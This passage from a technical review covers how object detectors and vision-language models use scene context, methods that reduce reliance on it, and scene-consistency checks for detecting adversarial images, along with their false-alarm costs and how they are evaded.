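| Ordinary photographs | 50.7 |
| The same, plus objects pasted at random | 50.7 |
| The same, plus objects pasted in plausible places | 57.5 |
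| Every object enlarged and pasted back where it was | 51.6 |
| Every object pasted into a random scene | 33.8 |

Pasting every object into a random scene lowered the detector's score by 17 points, but pasting every object back into its own scene didn't lower it, so pasting artifacts alone don't explain the drop. They may still have contributed, because a detector that can't learn from the scene may rely more on the pasted borders. The drop varied by category. The score fell from 47.8 to 20.9 for boats, but only from 48.8 to 42.0 for birds.

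These results show that context helps a detector on ordinary photographs. Dvornik and colleagues didn't test their detectors on misplaced objects, and training on images with objects pasted only where they belong could make errors on misplaced objects more common.

### Pasting training objects beside unusual partners

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, did the opposite and pasted objects beside partners they rarely appear with. They score each pair of COCO categories by normalised pointwise mutual information:

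NPMI(i, j) = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

The score is 1 if two categories always appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never appear together. If each appears in 10% of pictures and they appear together in 5%, the score is log 5 / log 20, or 0.54.

When the program chooses an object to paste, it gives each category a weight of e^(3.5A), where A = (1 − NPMI)/2. NPMI (normalized pointwise mutual information) measures how strongly the category is associated with the largest object already in the picture. A category that never appears with that object is about 15 times as likely to be chosen as one with an NPMI of 0.54.

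They used this method late in training, on models that had already learned from ordinary pasting. They then tested the models on COCO photographs in which an object appears with other objects that are either typical or atypical for it. The figures are average precision (AP) for Co-DINO, a detector, and F1 for DINOv3, a vision transformer trained here as a classifier.

| Model and training | Overall | Typical partners | Atypical partners | Gap |
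|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ordinary | 51.8 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 |
| Co-DINO, ordinary pasting | 52.1 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 |
| Co-DINO, unusual partners added | 52.9 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |
| Co-DINO, Mosaic | 45.8 | 46.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 |
| DINOv3, ordinary | 81.9 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 |
| DINOv3, ordinary pasting | 82.1 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 |
| DINOv3, unusual partners added | 82.5 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 |

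Adding unusual object pairings to the training images improved results on both kinds of picture. Training still included the original photographs, so the models could keep learning the usual associations. Mosaic, which stitches several photographs together, produced the smallest gap between the two kinds for Co-DINO, but only because it made the detector worse on everything.

Ordinary pasting produced most of the reduction in DINOv3's gap. For another detector, Grounding DINO, adding unusual partners to the best ordinary pasting method slightly widened the gap, from 5.6 to 6.0 points. The late stage also added generated scenes and averaged the new weights with the old ones, so its gains may not all come from the choice of partners.

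The gains were much larger on generated pictures. When objects were shown beside things they never appear with in COCO's training photographs, the ordinary DINOv3 found 67% of them, while the version trained on unusual pairings found 97%, the same as people. When objects were shown alone, both models and people found 98% to 100%. This is fairly strong evidence that the ordinary model's errors were avoidable, although the extra training scenes came from the same image generator as the test pictures.

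### Weighting context by confidence

The network of Bomatter and colleagues, CRTNet, keeps context but gives it less weight when the object is clear. It makes one prediction from a crop of the object and another from the crop and the whole picture together. A small additional network estimates how far to trust the object-only prediction and outputs a number p between 0 and 1. The final probability of each label is

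final = p × object-only + (1 − p) × context-aware

Suppose a mug is on a bathroom shelf. The object-only prediction gives "mug" 90% and "toothbrush holder" 10%, while the context-aware prediction gives them 30% and 70%. If p, the weight on the object-only prediction, is 0.8, the final probability of "mug" is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If the mug is blurred, the object-only prediction might give "mug" 60% and the context-aware prediction 20%, with p at 0.3. The final probability of "mug" is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%, so the network answers "toothbrush holder".

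During training, each of the two predictions has its own penalty for errors, so both keep improving even when p gives one of them little weight. A third penalty, on the final answer, trains the network to set p.

This average differs from the Bayesian rule, which multiplies odds. The context-aware prediction already uses both the object and the scene, so it would need no correction if its prior were correct and its probabilities calibrated. Averaging it with the object-only prediction guards against a wrong prior, but only to a limited extent, because p depends only on the object's features and an odd scene can't raise p.

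Bomatter and colleagues tested versions of the network with parts removed. The full network was consistently more accurate than one that always used the context-aware prediction. The object-only version was slightly better at recognizing some misplaced objects but could not use normal surroundings to aid recognition. Using the same image encoder for the object and the scene also lowered accuracy.

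The weighting did not prevent all context errors, since the full network still did worse on the cut-and-paste pictures with a wrong background than on those with no background.

### Recognising the object and the whole picture separately

The 2024 method of Janouskova and colleagues separates the evidence from the object and its context more completely. A detector first finds the object from a general prompt such as "dog". One classifier, trained only on crops, classifies the object from its crop, and another uses the whole picture. A simple rule then combines their predictions. If the detector finds nothing, the system uses only the prediction from the whole picture.

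The rules tested include one that chooses the more confident answer and another that learns how much weight to give each classifier for each label. A more cautious rule uses the answer from the crop whenever that answer's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise chooses the more confident of the two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "selected rule" means the rule that did best on validation pictures.

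| Test set | Whole picture | Crop | Both, selected rule | Both, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 90.3 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| FungiTastic (fungi) | 43.2 | 43.1 | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Hard ImageNet, usual backgrounds | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 81.3 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 87.2 |
| Spawrious (generated dogs) | 43.2 | 91.3 | 43.0 | 91.3 |

In Spawrious, each dog breed has its own type of background in the training pictures, but the pairings change in the test pictures. The validation pictures had the same pairings as the training pictures, so they could not reveal errors caused by relying on the background. The selected rule therefore relied on the whole picture and lost the entire benefit of the crop. Choosing the right weight for context requires either pictures in which context is sometimes misleading or a decision in advance to be cautious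 about using it.

Some of the gains come simply from combining two networks. On the fungi, two whole-picture networks reached 48.5%, slightly better than a crop network paired with a whole-picture network. On the unusual backgrounds in Hard ImageNet, the mixed pair did better than two whole-picture networks (82.9%) or two crop networks (86.6%). The Hard ImageNet results are optimistic because the detector received the correct label as its prompt.

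With SigLIP2, which needed no retraining, choosing the more confident answer raised average accuracy across seven test sets from 93.7% to 94.3%. On CounterAnimal's uncommon backgrounds, however, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.2%. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the drop partly to animals that are hard to detect, such as thin spiders, and partly to problems in the dataset.

### Changing how vision-language models use context

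Li, Ling and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions made the same way as ORIC's but from different photographs. For each question, the model generated eight responses. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, and training made responses with above-average rewards more likely.

F1 on ORIC rose from 79.6 to 82.8, mostly because the model less often reported objects that were absent. It made this error on 10.2% of the questions about absent objects, down from 15.3%, while its miss rate for unexpected objects fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%.

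The model probably didn't just learn to reject the answer the scene suggested, even though that answer was wrong in every training question, because its score also rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on AMBER, a more general test of objects, attributes and relations. But this compares the model only with itself before training. Showing that the unusual questions caused the gain would require training another copy on 600 ordinary questions.

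*HII-DPO* (2026) also targets false reports. It combines pictures from which an expected object has been removed, such as a kitchen without its sink, with a training method that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

Some models can correct similar errors without retraining. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 solved examples in the prompt before asking about pictures of, for example, a peacock with three legs or a stop sign with the wrong shape. The largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points of accuracy on pictures that contradicted expectations and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unexpected pictures but lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. When counting legs, both models lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals.

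Since the weights didn't change, the larger models must already have been able to extract much of the needed evidence from the pictures. The examples may have corrected how the models weighed that evidence. Where possible, half of the examples were counterintuitive, so they were also evidence that odd pictures were common in this test, and a rational observer would adjust its prior accordingly. The test is only indirect evidence about scenes because it mostly concerns objects' own properties and positions.

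### What the changes cost

The interventions differ in whether they remove context or change how much weight it gets.

| Intervention | What happens to context | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | Training makes it uninformative | 12.7 points on original pictures, apparently mostly from editing |
| Crops alone | Most of it is removed | Little or none in the trained classifiers above, but the system must find the object |
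| Split features | It remains available | 0.2 points with the usual companion, plus labels for both objects |
| Unusual partners | Its usual associations become weaker | No loss in overall accuracy, but extra training and cut-out objects |
| Confidence weighting | It counts less when the object looks clear | Two image encoders and a box around the object |
| Crop and whole picture | A rule chooses or combines the answers | Up to twice the computation, and a rule that may fail in new settings |
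| ORIC fine-tuning | Rewards discourage answers based on expectation alone | Extra training, with no loss on the two other benchmarks tested |

Several methods lower accuracy only slightly, which suggests that ordinary training gives context more weight than it needs to. Most of these methods keep context available, so their results don't show that it is useless. Dvornik and colleagues' detectors lost far more accuracy when no training object appeared in its usual scene. Cropping can also lower the accuracy of a network that has learned from whole pictures, as it did for SigLIP2 on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

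## Checking scene consistency to detect adversarial images

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The change is often too slight for people to notice, or it looks harmless, like a few stickers on a stop sign.

Many attacks target one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. If stickers make a detector label a stop sign "speed limit", the picture still contains a zebra crossing and a street name sign, which rarely appear with speed limit signs. A program that has learned which objects usually appear together can flag the conflict, much as the tree and random-field models did with ordinary false detections. This is called a context-consistency check.

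An attacker can make a detector mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. These attacks disrupt the scene's consistency to different degrees, so a check may catch one attack but not another.

### Learning what normal surroundings look like

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels each one. The check works in four steps:

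1. A second network links every region to all the others and to the whole picture, and updates each region's features with information from them.
2. For each region, the program stores the original features and the numbers that controlled how much the other regions changed them. Together these form the region's context profile.
3. Each class has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The "boat" autoencoder trains only on profiles from clean images, so it learns to rebuild the profiles of real boats.
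4. For a new picture, the program uses the autoencoder for whatever label the detector gave. If an attack has turned a bird into a "boat", the "boat" autoencoder rebuilds the bird's profile badly. An error above a chosen threshold raises the alarm.

The background has an autoencoder too, which can catch a hidden object because its profile doesn't look like background.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean regions flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two attacked regions have errors of 9 and 4, and three clean ones have errors of 5, 2 and 1. The attacked region has the larger error in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

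The table shows the AUC for digital attacks. Feature squeezing, an older method, compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the colours and smoothing the image.

| Check | PASCAL, changed label | PASCAL, hidden | PASCAL, invented | COCO, changed label | COCO, hidden | COCO, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Object co-occurrence only | 0.68 | – | – | 0.61 | – | – |
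| Region features only | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Full context profile | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Li, Zhu and colleagues also simulated stickers on objects, bringing the total to 12 tests. The full method's AUC was above 0.95 in nine of them. For COCO, they trained autoencoders only for the 11 categories with the most examples.

The region's own features worked nearly as well as the full profile, and co-occurrence alone worked much worse than either. These results don't show that context contributed most to detection, although the region's features already contain some context through their receptive fields.

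Explicit context helped more when false alarms had to be rare. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs, the full method caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the version with only region features caught 33%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the full method caught 93% and the other version 91%. The AUC hides this difference because it covers every false-alarm rate, including rates too high to be practical.

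### Describing the scene as a sentence

The first method depends on the internal features of Faster R-CNN. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses only the detector's list of objects, so its check also works with other detectors. It divides the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and turns each object into a "word" that combines its label with its grid cell. The words for one picture form a sentence, and PASCAL's 20 categories give 180 possible words.

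A language model learns to fill in missing words by training on human labels of ordinary photographs. To check a new picture, the program hides each word in the picture's labels in turn and records the model's confidence in that word, given the others. The lowest confidence is the picture's consistency score.

The check detected changed and invented labels with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.90 across two detectors and both datasets. For hidden objects, the AUC was 0.74 on PASCAL and 0.55 on COCO, hardly better than guessing. Yin and colleagues explain that COCO pictures contain more objects, so the scene usually still makes sense when one is missing. They left out pictures with a single object because the check needs at least two.

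The check detected a bird relabelled "boat" and a horse relabelled "dining table", both of which the autoencoders had missed, but not a bus relabelled "car".

### Which changes a check would flag

In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) call a picture inconsistent if it contains two labels that never appeared together in the training photographs. A stricter version of this rule requires each pair to have appeared together more than a minimum number of times.

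Suppose a picture shows a person, a car and a bus, and an attack targets the bus. The table gives invented counts of the training photographs in which each new label for the bus appears with a person and with a car.

| The bus becomes | With a person | With a car | Rule: never together | Rule: 20 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 900 | 1,100 | Passes | Passes |
| Boat | 600 | 45 | Passes | Passes |
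| Dining table | 2,500 | 6 | Passes | Flagged |
| Toaster | 60 | 0 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Nothing (hidden) | – | – | Passes | Passes |

Neither rule can detect an attack that hides an object in a previously consistent picture, because removing an object creates no new pairs. A language model can do slightly better because it may assign the remaining objects a lower probability when the hidden one is missing.

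The stricter rule catches the dining table, but it would also flag a real dining table beside a car at a garage sale. Even the lenient rule flags some real combinations. If two objects appear together in one of every 10,000 photographs, a training set of 5,000 photographs has a 61% chance of not including the pair.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The stop-sign results look less impressive when attacks are rare. Suppose a system sees a million stop signs and someone has altered 100 of them, or one in 10,000. The table applies the detection rates that Li, Zhu and colleagues measured.

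| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 | about 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 1% | 74 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 93 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |

Even at the strictest setting, about 19 of every 20 alarms are false. If one sign in 100 were under attack instead, 85% of the alarms at that setting would be real. The check could therefore be useful on a website that attackers often target but a nuisance in a car. A camera taking ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per picture would mean 36 false alarms an hour.

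Those rates come from COCO photographs, in which most objects are in their usual places. A real stop sign on a student's bedroom wall clashes with its surroundings in the same way as an attacked object. Suppose 1% of the million signs are out of place and the check flags half of those. That adds 5,000 false alarms and lowers the share of alarms that are real attacks from 5.1% to 0.9%.

If the correct label for a misplaced object fits the scene as badly as a false label does, no threshold can separate the two, as with the real and false sofas in the tree model. A system that rejects any label that sets off an alarm will also reject correct labels for misplaced objects, which is the kind of error researchers try to prevent by reducing reliance on context.

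### Attacks that fit the scene

A consistency check gives no protection against a wrong label that suits the scene, and attackers who know about the check can aim for such labels. *ADC* (2021) tested such attacks on PASCAL and COCO. The attacks fooled the detector in over 85% of attempts in most settings and evaded the published context checks in over 80%. Cai and colleagues found that attacks designed to keep a scene consistent fooled context-aware detectors much more often than attacks that ignored context, even when the attacker never saw the system's outputs.

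The AUCs above 0.95 therefore apply to attackers who did not try to avoid the check. Yin and colleagues argue that attacks that keep the scene consistent tend to do less harm, since a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid hitting it. That is plausible for swaps between similar vehicles, but it doesn't apply to hidden objects. A street scene is still consistent when an attack hides one pedestrian from the detector, and failing to detect a pedestrian is among the most dangerous errors a car can make.

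### How reliance on context helps attackers

Using context can also give attackers more places to interfere. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a specially computed patch in the top-left corner of PASCAL pictures. The patch covered less than 6% of the picture and never touched the objects under attack. They computed one patch per category and tested it on pictures not used to compute it. The mean AP of the detector YOLOv2 fell from 76.9 to 56.2. AP for aeroplanes fell from 79.3 to 29.7, but AP for dining tables hardly changed.

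In a related test, a white patch, a patch of random noise and a picture of an out-of-place object each changed AP by no more than 0.3 points, so an odd object in the corner evidently did no harm by itself. The computed patches probably work through feature interference, as Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected their pasted elephant did, and needn't involve learned co-occurrence.

Saha and colleagues then tried to limit the influence of the surroundings:

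| Version of YOLOv2 | Mean AP, clean pictures | Mean AP, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Training penalises influence from outside the object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Training pictures include pasted out-of-place objects | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Smaller receptive fields | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The penalty nearly halved the damage and lowered the score on clean pictures by less than one point. Smaller receptive fields removed the damage completely but lowered the score by 17 points. Some of that drop must come from other effects of the change, because smaller filters also reduce what the network can learn and make large objects harder to recognise.

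The penalty reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that YOLOv2 relied on context more than it needed to on these pictures. But PASCAL objects are mostly large, so the same penalty might reduce performance more where objects are small and context matters more.

### Checks that compare separate sources of evidence

Several newer checks look for disagreement between two analyses of the same picture, so they don't depend on which objects usually appear together. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the output of a detector with that of a separate network that outlines objects. An object counts as consistent if both networks give it the same label in about the same place. If the detector finds ten objects, the other network finds eight, and seven match, the shares of matching objects are 0.70 and 0.875, and the picture's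 score is their harmonic mean, 0.78.

On 1,000 street pictures, the check's AUC was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of networks and 0.999 for the best pair. It was still 0.95 when the attack was also designed to make the two networks agree. The main tests used fairly strong alterations, and the check was less accurate with weaker ones. If both networks recognise a real sofa on a road, the check does not flag the image, which is a clear advantage over checking co-occurrence.

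Comparing two descriptions of the same scene can also reveal an attack. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) compares a camera's description of a scene with one from LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. In its example, an attacker shifts a pedestrian in the LiDAR data, so the two descriptions no longer match. *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (2025) compares new views with a stored description of the same scene. This reveals missing objects, but only in places the system already knows.

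*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks a road user's label against its size, surface texture, movement and interactions with others. A car that an attack has relabelled "person" is still the size of a car, and the driver behind it still keeps a distance. Most of this evidence comes from the object itself, so it should remain useful when the object is somewhere unusual. The system detected and corrected more than 99% of misclassified objects in tests that included driving a real car. Yu and colleagues concede that it is "not bulletproof" against attackers who know how it works.

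### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model seems well suited to judging whether a scene makes sense, and researchers have tried several ways of using one:

- Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, make a classifier decline to answer when the text and image representations of its input disagree.
- *MirrorCheck* (2024) has the model describe the picture, generates a new picture from the description and compares the two.
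- Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how an image matches many general prompts, and look for patterns that differ from those of clean images.
- *VALD* (2026) uses cheap tests to clear most pictures and saves the expensive reasoning for the rest. It compares answers across slightly transformed copies of a picture, so it can accept an error that appears in every copy.

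Vision-language models also miss unexpected objects, as Li, Ling and colleagues found with ORIC, so a vision-language judge may reject a correct label for the same reason that a detector would have missed the object. The judge may also be open to attack. In one test in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), robustness to a patch depended more on the particular model than on its type. Two small vision-language models failed in 100% and 97.6% of cases, about as often as the worst detectors. The detector YOLO-World failed in 18.2%, less often than three of the five vision-language models.

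### Where consistency checks are still useful

False alarms matter less if responding to each one takes little time or computation. In the stop-sign example, a false-alarm rate of 1% would send about 10,000 signs in a million for a second check, along with 74 of the 100 altered ones. That check could use a different classifier on a tight crop, a few more frames of video, or a human reviewer. It needs to use evidence that the first detector didn't, or the same attack may fool both. The system can keep the original label unless the new evidence contradicts it, so a real stop sign in a bedroom would still be labeled correctly.

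A scene consistency check also limits which attacks work. An attacker may still be able to make a detector miss a stop sign, but probably can't make it label the sign a toaster, which would be out of place on a street. Combining it with checks on appearance, movement or a second sensor leaves fewer successful attacks than any one check would.

The same methods can also detect real objects that are out of place. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) converts a robot's view into a list of objects and uses a language model to find combinations that could confuse the robot. Such a monitor might flag the lorry loaded with traffic lights. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) looks for subjects that appear normal in themselves but don't belong in their surroundings. Flagging a real sofa on a road is correct for these systems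 but would be a false alarm for an attack detector.
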